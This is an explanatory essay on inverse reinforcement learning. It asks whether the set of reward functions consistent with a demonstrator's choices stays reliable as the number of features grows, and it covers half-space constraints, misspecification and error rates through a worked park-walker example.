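# Is the set of reward functions consistent with observed choices a reliable target for inverse reinforcement learning in high dimensions?

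## What is the set of reward functions consistent with observed choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL is appealing in practice because, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli observed in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people are uncomfortable describing their intent and much more comfortable demonstrating what they believe to be the right behaviour.

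Behaviour rarely determines a unique reward function. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give the example of someone who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. If that person chose well, the muffin is worth at least as much to them as either alternative. We can't infer how much more it is worth, or whether the cake is worth more than the soup, so infinitely many sets of values fit the choice. Watching for longer does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

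One response is to describe every reward function that fits the observed choices, called the consistent set, instead of looking for a single one. Whether this set is a reliable target when a reward depends on hundreds of features, rather than three dishes, is partly a question of geometry and partly one of statistics.

### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is its average total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied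 by γᵗ. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return from any state.

In a large problem nobody can list a reward for every state. Researchers usually describe each state s by a vector φ(s) of d features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

The weights w are unknown, and d is the number of features. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the linearity assumption unrestrictive because a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state. This is mathematically correct, but it helps only if the chosen features include what the demonstrator cares about.

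A linear reward makes the return linear too. Write μ_π for the discounted total of each feature that policy π is expected to collect. These d numbers are the policy's feature expectations:

μ_π = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], and the return of π is w · μ_π

The environment and the policy affect expected return only through μ_π, and the agent's values affect it only through w. Ranking policies therefore means ordering their points μ_π in d-dimensional space by how far they lie along the direction w.

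### From an optimal policy to half-spaces

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their proof starts from Bellman's optimality condition, under which a policy is optimal exactly when the agent cannot do better in any state by taking one different action and then returning to the policy. Oh sets out the proof line by line in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

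Suppose the policy takes action a₁ in every state. (Relabelling the actions makes this true of any deterministic policy.) Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and V the vector of returns from each state. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains, for every other action a, is

P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every state

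The returns satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, which gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. Substituting this for V yields Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The environment and the policy determine the coefficients of R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in R, one for each state and each rejected action.

Features reduce the unknowns from one per state to d. Let μ(s,a) stand for the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. In the form that Brown and Niekum use, the condition becomes

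w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there, and every alternative b. Each of these is a half-space constraint. The weight vectors that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary that runs through the origin, at right angles to the difference in feature expectations. The consistent set is the region that all the half-spaces share.

That region is a convex cone because every boundary passes through the origin. If w satisfies the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of w, since both sides scale together. If w and w′ both satisfy them, so does w + w′, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. In two dimensions the cone is a wedge, and in three it is typically an infinite pyramid with its tip at the origin.

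Brown and Niekum draw the wedge for a grid world with six cells, some white and one grey, and an exit in the upper left corner. All weights consistent with the full optimal policy give both colours negative reward and make grey bad enough to justify a detour from the top right cell.

An observer seldom has the full policy. Given a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded pairs of a state and the action taken in it, the observer would naturally keep the inequalities for those pairs and drop the rest. Dropping inequalities can enlarge the cone, and its size can depend more on which choices the observer sees than on how many. In the grid world, one demonstration left open the possibility that white and grey are equally bad, while a demonstration from the top right cell would have produced the same cone as the whole policy.

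The vector μ(s,b) assumes that the agent follows π after taking the rejected action b, but a recording may not show what the agent would do at that point. Brown and Niekum can compute the vector because they study a teacher whose policy is available. Someone who has only recordings has to estimate or assume how the agent would continue.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, compare whole policies instead. If μ_E denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations, they admit every w for which

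w · μ_E ≥ w · μ − ε for the feature expectations μ of every possible policy

The slack ε allows for a demonstrator who falls slightly short of the best policy. There are infinitely many inequalities, but testing a particular w takes only one run of a planning algorithm to find the best policy under w. If that policy beats the demonstrator's by no more than ε, w passes. The test doesn't require guessing how the demonstrator would react to an untried move.

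### The zero reward and the choice of scale

When w = 0, every half-space constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the zero reward is in the consistent set whatever the agent did. All policies are optimal under this reward, so it does not predict any particular behaviour.

Rewards on the boundary of the cone have a milder form of the same defect. As Brown, Schneider and colleagues point out in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), the observed policy is optimal under such a reward, but so is at least one other policy, which may do poorly under the demonstrator's reward. Membership in the set is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reward to be aligned with the demonstrator's. Brown and Niekum had stated, as a proposition, that any reward in the set leads to a policy with no loss, so long as the reward is not constant across states. That holds where every inequality is strict, because the observed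 policy is then the only optimal one, but it can fail on the boundary.

Doubling all the weights doubles every return without changing any ranking, so researchers cannot infer a reward's scale from behaviour and have to fix it by convention. Huang and colleagues keep each weight between −1 and 1, and Metelli and colleagues (2023) put the same limits on the reward of every state and action. These limits bound the set, which is necessary to define its volume or an error of a given size. The bounded set still includes zero, but setting the length of w to exactly 1 removes it and turns the set into a patch of directions on a sphere.

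Fixing the scale of the reward weights loses no generality when the inequalities are exact, since every positive multiple of a consistent reward is also consistent. The scale matters once the inequalities allow slack, because an ε of 0.1 is a looser allowance when the weights are tiny than when they are large. This means ε can't be interpreted until the scale is fixed.

### Why the true reward belongs

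The set of reward functions consistent with observed choices contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. The true reward is the one the demonstrator is in fact pursuing, so it belongs to the set if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) notes this in passing. The argument does not depend on the number of features.

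The argument does depend on its assumptions of an optimal demonstrator, exact knowledge of the policy and the transition probabilities, and a true reward that the chosen features can express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every IRL method needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward, and that the real relation between human preferences and behaviour is very complex. Whether a reward is consistent with behaviour therefore depends on which model is used.

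The set has several names. Brown and Niekum call it the behavioural equivalence class of a policy, Brown and colleagues the consistent reward set, and Huang and colleagues the consistent reward polytope. Since 2021, theorists have mostly called it the feasible reward set, or just the feasible set. The definitions differ slightly. Lazzati and colleagues, for example, require only that the policy be optimal from the start of the task, so it need not be optimal from states the demonstrator never reaches.

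Metelli and colleagues, in 2021, also do without features and let the reward be a separate number for each state and action. They show that a reward r is then in the set exactly when someone can write it as

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a)

where s′ is the next state, V is any function of the state, and ζ(s,a) is zero for actions the demonstrator plays and any non-negative number for the others. V sets the level of return in each state, and ζ is the price of an action the demonstrator avoided. The formula makes the remaining freedom plain: one arbitrary number for every state, and one arbitrary penalty for every unused action. If all the penalties are zero, every action is as good as every other, so the set includes a whole family of rewards that are as uninformative as zero.

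### A worked example with two features

For example, a walker comes to a different fork in a park on each of three mornings. The walker's reward is a weighted sum of two features of the path, shade and quiet, with weights w₁ and w₂. Each fork offers two paths with no further decisions, so each path's feature expectations are the discounted sums of its shade and quiet. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the first stretch of path is not discounted. A path with shade 2 and quiet 1 on its first stretch, and shade 2 and quiet 0 on its second, has feature expectations (2 + 0.5 × 2, 1 + 0.5 × 0) = (3, 1).

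| Fork | Path taken | Path rejected | Difference | Constraint | Angle still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | w₂ ≤ 2w₁ | 180° |
| 2 | (1, 4) | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) | w₂ ≥ w₁/3 | 45° |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | w₂ ≥ w₁ | 18.4° |

The first fork rules out half of all weight directions, but the walker could still dislike both shade and quiet. The second confines the weights to a wedge between 18.4° and 63.4° from the shade axis, where both weights are positive. The third raises the lower edge to 45°. This leaves w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ 2w₁, so the walker values a unit of quiet at between one and two units of shade. If the two weights must add up to 1, the set is the line segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3).

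The second fork is redundant. Anyone who values quiet at least as much as shade also values it at least a third as much, so the first and third forks alone give the same wedge. On the wedge's lower edge, where the two weights are equal, the paths at the third fork tie, and an agent with that reward might take either.

### From one reward to the whole set

Ng and Russell described the set in order to choose a single reward from it. Their heuristic favours rewards under which departing from the observed policy reduces expected return as much as possible. Later researchers proposed other criteria, including maximum margin and maximum entropy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) instead presents an algorithm that may never recover the demonstrator's reward but produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator's under that unknown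 reward.

That is enough for imitation in the same environment, but not for understanding why the demonstrator acted or for reusing the reward in a different environment. Metelli and colleagues named these last two purposes in 2021 when they turned to the whole set. They studied the set because an IRL algorithm is in effect a rule for picking one member, so an error in the reward it returns mixes the effects of limited data with those of the rule's arbitrary choice. Studying the whole set removes the rule from the analysis. In their 2023 paper, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli describe the change as postponing the selection of a reward, which seems accurate, since a user who needs one policy still has to deal with the ambiguity later.

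To be a reliable target, the set would have to contain the true reward, be possible to estimate from a realistic amount of data, and be narrow enough to act on. It can meet one of these requirements while failing another.

The set an observer actually computes may not contain the true reward. Suppose the walker's true weights are (2, 3), so that quiet is worth 1.5 times as much as shade, and the observer misjudges the quiet on the path taken at the third fork as 2.6 instead of 3. The difference becomes (−1, 0.6) and the constraint becomes w₂ ≥ 1.67w₁, which excludes the true reward. The mistaken wedge is thinner than the correct one, so the observer would probably think it the better result.

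Theorists usually measure how well an algorithm estimates this set by the Hausdorff distance, under which two sets are close if every reward in each has a near neighbour in the other. Both directions are necessary. Metelli and colleagues noted in 2021 that if only the rewards in the exact set needed neighbours, an algorithm could return every possible reward, and the result would contain the true reward but be useless. A small Hausdorff distance guarantees that the estimated set contains a reward near the true one, but not that it contains the true reward itself. In the bounds that Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023, the amount of data needed to make the two sets close depends on the number of states and actions.

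Whether the set is narrow enough depends on the decision. At the three forks, any reward strictly inside the correct wedge reproduces the walker's choices. But suppose a guide must choose for the walker at a new fork, between a shady path worth (5, 1) and a quiet path worth (1, 4). With equal weights, the shady path wins by 6 to 5. If quiet counts double, the quiet path wins by 9 to 7. Both rewards are in the set. Under the true weights, the shady path is worth 13 and the quiet path 14, so a guide who picks the shady path incurs a regret of 1, where regret is the value lost, measured by the true reward, by acting on an inferred one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) raise this concern in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The members of the set are equally plausible, and picking the wrong one can make the application fail. If one path had more of both shade and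 quiet, the same wedge would be narrow enough, because every reward in it would favor that path.

A set can also have a small volume without being narrow. Brown and Niekum describe a demonstrator who takes two equally good actions in the same state on different occasions. These choices imply opposite inequalities, which together force an equality, so the volume of the cone drops to zero. The equality confines the weights to a line when there are two features, but with a hundred features it can leave them free to vary in ninety-nine dimensions.

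## What must hold for the true reward to be in the set?

The true reward is in the consistent set only if it satisfies every half-space constraint inferred from the demonstrator's choices. It can violate a constraint if the demonstrator made a mistake, if the alternative wasn't available to them, or if the observer used the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. It can also do so if the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about. These problems can arise as easily with few features as with many.

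The walker in the park has true weights of 2 for shade and 3 for quiet. At the third fork, the better path is worth 11 and the other 10. Suppose the walker is distracted and takes the path worth 10. The constraint becomes w₂ ≤ w₁, and the observer concludes that a unit of quiet is worth between 1/3 and 1 unit of shade. The true value is 1.5, but the set isn't empty, so the observer has no reason to suspect an error.

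### Which mistakes can a model of choice absorb?

One remedy is to add slack to the inequalities, and another is to replace the assumption of optimality with a model of choice that allows for mistakes. Two such models are common. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Better actions are more likely, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A causal-entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its actions unpredictable.

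In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how far a real demonstrator can depart from each model before the inference goes wrong. They suppose that the observer has unlimited data and picks a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The model is robust to a departure if every reward the observer could pick is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, rank all policies in the same order.

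| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is uncertain even without an error) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Causal-entropy | No simple description | A wrong α only |

The result for optimality is nearly true by definition. An observer who assumes optimality treats the actions taken in each state as the best ones, so a demonstrator who takes worse actions makes the observer wrong about which are best. Half-space constraints are slightly more lenient, because they still hold when the demonstrator takes only one of several equally good actions. The Boltzmann model is much more robust to mistakes. If a commuter takes the best of three routes half the time and the others 30% and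 20% of the time, an observer who assumes this model will identify the best route whatever the reason for the lapses. The inference fails when some bias makes a worse action the most common one.

This test is stricter than containment because it requires every reward in the set to be equivalent to the true one. Containment requires only that the true reward be in the set. But under the optimality model, even containment fails if a single observed choice is strictly worse, under the true reward, than a listed alternative.

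A test with only two outcomes can't distinguish a small error from a large one, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, the paper shows that the error in the inferred reward is guaranteed to stay within ε only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one.

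They also prove that if a model of choice is continuous, meaning that a slight change in reward changes the policy only slightly, then no error bound below 1 can be guaranteed, however close the observed policy is to the predicted one. For example, if a demonstrator is almost indifferent between policies, tilting the reward slightly in one direction or the opposite direction hardly alters the behaviour, but the two resulting rewards rank policies in reverse order. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't help, because a reward can contain large numbers that cancel out along every path.

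Demonstrators like this barely care what they do, so the example doesn't show that a small error ruins the inference for someone with strong preferences. Skalse and Abate nevertheless conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification.

### The discount factor and the dynamics

The feature expectations in each inequality depend on the discount factor and on the transition probabilities, or dynamics. The observer often has to guess the discount factor. At the first fork, the path the walker took had shade 2 and quiet 1 on its first stretch, then shade 2 and quiet 0 on its second. Suppose the rejected path had shade 1 and quiet 0, then shade 0 and quiet 4. With the walker's discount factor of 0.5, the totals are (3, 1) and (1, 2), as before.

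An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates (3.8, 1) and (1, 3.6), which tightens the constraint from w₂ ≤ 2w₁ to about w₂ ≤ 1.08w₁. The constraints from the other forks don't change if their paths have all their shade and quiet on the first stretch. The observer then mistakes the walker's impatience for a weaker interest in quiet, and concludes that quiet is worth between 1 and 1.08 units of shade, which excludes the true value of 1.5.

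Skalse and Abate prove that the observer needs exactly the right discount factor and dynamics to guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. They prove this for all three standard models and for nearly any other natural one.

The argument about discounting uses a transformation called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a whole path the additions cancel, apart from −Φ(s₀) at the start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and behaviour can't reveal Φ. Now suppose the observer uses γ₁ while the demonstrator's discount factor is γ₂. The addition that the observer regards as harmless is

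γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless. The remainder is a reward for reaching particular states, and since Φ is arbitrary, it can be large enough to outweigh everything else. The observer therefore can't exclude rewards with quite different optimal policies, except in an environment where actions don't affect the next state. A similar argument applies to the dynamics. Shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes doesn't change behaviour if the average stays the same, but an observer with the wrong probabilities calculates the wrong average.

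Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising, since researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They add that the result concerns exact equivalence, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly correct policies. The result can also fail when the rewards come from a restricted class, such as linear rewards. A weighted sum of a few features can't reproduce most choices of Φ, though adding features lets it reproduce more of them.

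### Can the observer learn the model of choice from behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward function and the model of how they choose. We therefore can't avoid the damage a wrong model does by inferring the model along with the reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and the observer sees only the policy.

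For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function. Unlike ordinary reward ambiguity, this problem doesn't necessarily go away when the observer watches the person in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that any policy a machine adopts without further assumptions has at least half the maximum possible regret under some candidate reward.

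When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that this preference doesn't help. A perfectly rational walker who likes shade and quiet takes the same path at every fork as a perfectly perverse walker who dislikes both and always picks the path they like least. Turning one description into the other requires only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the descriptions are about equally simple.

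Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever action the person takes and assumes a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. It fits the behaviour perfectly, and its program is barely longer than a description of that behaviour. An accurate account of a human being would also have to specify the strength of each bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account must be more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture. Their formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

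Inferring the true reward requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and optimality is one example. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the reward.

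Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, show that a modest assumption can greatly change what a model infers about preferences. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of delay, a model that assumes optimality with random noise assigns a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, never assigns that conclusion a high probability. But a modeler who includes hyperbolic discounting has already decided that delay may be a weakness rather than a preference.

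A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still be wrong about their reward function, so checking its predictions is not an adequate safeguard. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

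Even a rational demonstrator can only choose among the options they know about. Suppose the third fork has another path, with shade 3 and quiet 2, that the walker has never noticed. It is worth 12, one more than the path they took. An observer who sees it on a map and assumes the walker knew about it adds the constraint w₂ ≥ 2w₁. The first fork already gave w₂ ≤ 2w₁, so the observer wrongly concludes that quiet is worth exactly twice as much as shade, even though an exact ratio is the most precise answer IRL can give. Steinhardt and Evans give the everyday example of someone who sets out for a café without knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew would conclude that they wanted a walk.

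Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. They simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 grid worlds with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The reward was a weighted sum of lava, reaching the goal and a penalty for each step. The simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them. The robot then updated its beliefs about the lava and step weights, assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational and had a different list of options from the real one. The researchers drew 24 pairs of lists for each kind of error and calculated regret relative to a robot that knew the real options, so some figures are negative.

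| Options the robot assumed | Could the person take the best option on either list? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real, some not | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some real, some not | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. Rare cases had very high regret, up to 24.7 in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2. These were all in the last row, where the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included shorter routes with even less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

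A proof by Freedman and colleagues explains why the first two figures mirror each other. The expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. The proof doesn't apply when the person can't take the best option. In a fifth grid world, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". That bias alone produced a regret of 0.666. These are toy worlds, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly drawn lists are not realistic.

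Under their division, the true reward stays in the set when the person chooses the best option across both lists, because all the half-space constraints are then true. When the robot's list includes a better option that the person couldn't choose, at least one constraint is false and the true reward is excluded. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options, because that makes the disastrous case in the last row less likely. For a set built from strict inequalities, it is safer to leave out doubtful options, because omitting one can widen the set but can't exclude the true reward, while including one can.

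### Features that are missing

Suppose the walker makes no mistakes, and the observer knows every path and the right discount factor but records only shade. At the first fork, the walker chooses a path with shade 3 over one with shade 1, so w₁ ≥ 0. At the second, they choose shade 1 over shade 2, so w₁ ≤ 0. Only w₁ = 0 satisfies both constraints. If the observer also records quiet, the same choices are consistent with a wedge-shaped set of rewards.

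Proposition 3.1 of *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) is a general version of this collapse. It covers tasks with a fixed number of stages, in which the reward at each stage is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. At each stage, the feature vectors for the states the demonstrator reaches form two groups, one for the actions taken there and one for the actions declined. According to the proposition, if no hyperplane separates the two groups at any stage, the only linear reward in the consistent set is zero everywhere.

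The reasoning is that, in the environments they study, the long-run value of an action is also a weighted sum of its features. The weights can differ between stages but not between states, so a single weight vector must favour the chosen actions in every state. In the park, the chosen paths have shade 3, 1 and 1, and the rejected ones have 1, 2 and 2, so no cut-off separates the two groups.

But pooling the states imposes an unnecessary requirement, since a chosen action only has to beat the alternatives in its own state. Suppose there is one feature, and the demonstrator picks an action with value 1/3 over one with value 0 in one state, and 1 over 2/3 in another. No cut-off separates {1/3, 1} from {0, 2/3}, yet any positive weight explains both choices. The set is certain to collapse when no non-zero weight vector makes every chosen action at least as good as the alternatives in the same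 state. The shade-only park meets this stricter condition.

Lazzati and colleagues call the set "unstable" because changing the action in a single state can reduce a continuum of rewards to one, or the reverse. A collapse is at least a warning that something is wrong with the model. An observer who missed the first fork would get no warning. The other two forks give w₁ ≤ 0, which suggests that the walker dislikes shade, although the true weight is 2. The quieter path was also the less shady one at both forks, so the observer concludes that the walker was avoiding shade when it was choosing quiet.

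A longer list of features is less likely to omit something important, but it also makes the warning rarer, because ruling out every non-zero weight vector in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 half-space constraints. Two were enough when the observer recorded only shade. A model with a hundred features needs at least 101. With fewer, some non-zero reward will always fit, however badly the observer has misunderstood the demonstrator.

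## Why can more features push the true reward out of the set?

Adding features does not by itself exclude the true reward. If the demonstrator is optimal and the constraints are exact, the true reward stays in the set regardless of the number of features. This holds even if the demonstrator doesn't care about some of the features, because their true weights are zero and they add nothing to either side of a comparison.

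Observers rarely have exact constraints, though. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) worked from recorded behaviour, including how clinicians wean patients off mechanical ventilators. Because they couldn't try a new policy on patients, they estimated its feature expectations from the recordings, giving more weight to those in which the clinicians acted as the new policy would. Such estimates are right on average but vary a lot when the sequence of decisions is long. Errors in them can tilt the boundary of a half-space far enough to exclude the true reward.

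An idealised model shows why this can happen more often as the number of features d grows. The true weights w and each difference x between the feature expectations of the chosen and rejected options are vectors of length 1. The differences point in random directions, except that the demonstrator always takes the better option, so w · x is never negative. The observer measures each entry of x with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The probabilities that follow are calculated from these assumptions, not measured from real demonstrators.

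### Choices become closer calls

The margin of a constraint is w · x, the amount by which the chosen option's reward exceeds the rejected one's. The squares of x's d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d. By symmetry, the squared component of x along w also averages 1/d, so a typical margin is about 1/√d, which is 0.5 with four features and 0.1 with a hundred.

The error does not shrink to match. It changes the measured margin by a weighted sum of d independent errors, and because w has length 1, the standard deviation of that sum is σ for every d. The constraint excludes the true reward when the error is negative and larger than the margin. If we treat the margin as normally distributed, which is a good approximation unless d is small, the true and measured margins have a correlation of 1/√(1 + σ²d). Two normal variables with correlation ρ and mean zero have opposite signs with probability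 arccos(ρ)/π, which here comes to

(1/π) arctan(σ√d)

| Features | Typical margin | Constraints that exclude the true reward, σ = 0.05 | The same, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 15% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 25% | 6% |

Averaging over more recordings reduces σ in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so cutting σ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 times as many recordings. An observer who goes from 4 features to 100 therefore needs 25 times as many recordings for each comparison to keep the error rate at 3%.

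This result depends on keeping the length of x fixed as features are added. That assumption fits a demonstrator who cares a little about many things but whose individual choices involve only a few of them. For example, a walker might care about a hundred features of a park but face two paths that differ only in shade and quiet. But if each new feature adds a difference between the options as large as the existing ones, the length of x grows with √d, and the typical margin and error rate stay the same. A feature with zero true weight also can't flip a constraint if the other differences stay the same, because any error in measuring it is multiplied by zero.

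When a constraint flips, the true reward violates it by less than the error in the measured margin, which is usually under 0.05 when σ is 0.05. Strict inequalities still exclude the true reward, however small the violation.

### The observer needs more constraints

More features also require more constraints. If there are fewer constraints than features, some direction v is perpendicular to every measured difference. Both v and −v then satisfy all the constraints as ties, and at least one of them is 90° or more from the true reward. So narrowing the direction of w to within 30°, for example, requires at least d constraints.

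When the constraints are exact, a fixed multiple of d constraints is enough in this model. A random boundary through the origin separates the true reward from a reward 30° away with probability 30/180, or 1/6, so that wrong reward satisfies all n constraints with probability (5/6)ⁿ. The number of distinct wrong directions to rule out grows exponentially with d, but this probability falls exponentially with n, so n only has to grow in proportion to d.

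Brown and colleagues found something similar in simulated grid worlds of a fixed size, where the number of constraints needed to define the set grew with the number of features. They also cite a proof that random constraints shrink the volume of the set exponentially, and infer that a logarithmic number of them is enough. But volume is a poor guide to accuracy in high dimensions. With a hundred features, ten random constraints rule out about 99.9% of all directions, yet most of the remaining directions are nearly at right angles to the true reward. Shrinking the set to the volume of a cone reaching 30° from the true reward would take about a hundred halvings.

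Each additional constraint is another chance to make a mistake, and a single false constraint excludes the true reward. If n constraints are independent and each is false with probability p, the true reward survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Here are the figures for ten constraints per feature and an error rate of 1%:

| Features | Constraints | Chance that the true reward survives |
|---|---|---|
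| 5 | 50 | 61% |
| 10 | 100 | 37% |
| 50 | 500 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.004% |

To raise the survival rate to 95% with fifty features, the observer would have to reduce the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

The table assumes the same error rate for every d, so it leaves out the effect of shrinking margins. If margins also shrink, about 150 of the thousand constraints would be false with a hundred features and σ = 0.05. To keep the expected number of false constraints constant, the observer would have to reduce σ in proportion to d^(−3/2), which means increasing the number of recordings per comparison in proportion to d³. Doubling the number of features would therefore require eight times as many recordings per comparison.

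Irrelevant features can push the true reward out of the set even though they can't flip a constraint directly. An observer who doesn't know that a feature is irrelevant needs extra comparisons to find out, and any of those comparisons may be wrong.

### A wrong set need not be empty

If false constraints contradict the true ones and leave only the zero reward, the observer can tell that something is wrong, but this takes at least d + 1 constraints. With d or fewer linearly independent constraints, the equations w · x = 1 always have a common solution, which satisfies every inequality w · x ≥ 0, even if the observer recorded all the choices backwards.

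Contradictions also remain unlikely for some time beyond that point. Imagine a demonstrator who has no preferences and tosses a coin at every choice. Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, worked out the chance that random points on a sphere all lie in the same hemisphere, which is also the chance that n random half-space constraints have a non-zero solution in common:

P = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

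C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to pick j items out of n−1.

*From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains the proof, which counts regions. The n boundaries cut the space of weights into regions, and each region corresponds to one pattern of choices. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns but usually fewer regions, and no reward fits a pattern without a region. For example, the three forks in the park give three lines through the origin, which cut the plane into six wedges. A walker can choose at the three forks in eight ways, and six of them fit some reward. Someone who tossed a coin at each fork would therefore seem to have consistent preferences three times out of four.

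*Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (2008) points out that the formula gives the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 2d constraints there are 2d − 1 tosses, so "at most d − 1 heads" means fewer heads than tails. An odd number of tosses can't end in a tie, so the probability is exactly one half.

| Constraints per feature | Chance of a common solution, 4 features | Chance of a common solution, 50 features |
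|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 81% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.002% |

With fifty features, then, 75 coin tosses would almost certainly pass for the choices of a rational agent.

Wendel's formula doesn't require the feature differences to be independent of each other. It needs only that reversing any of these vectors leaves their joint distribution unchanged and that no d of them are linearly dependent. In *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) give a new proof that explains why. They move the vectors continuously and show that whenever one pattern of signs becomes contradictory, another stops being contradictory, so the number of contradictory patterns stays the same.

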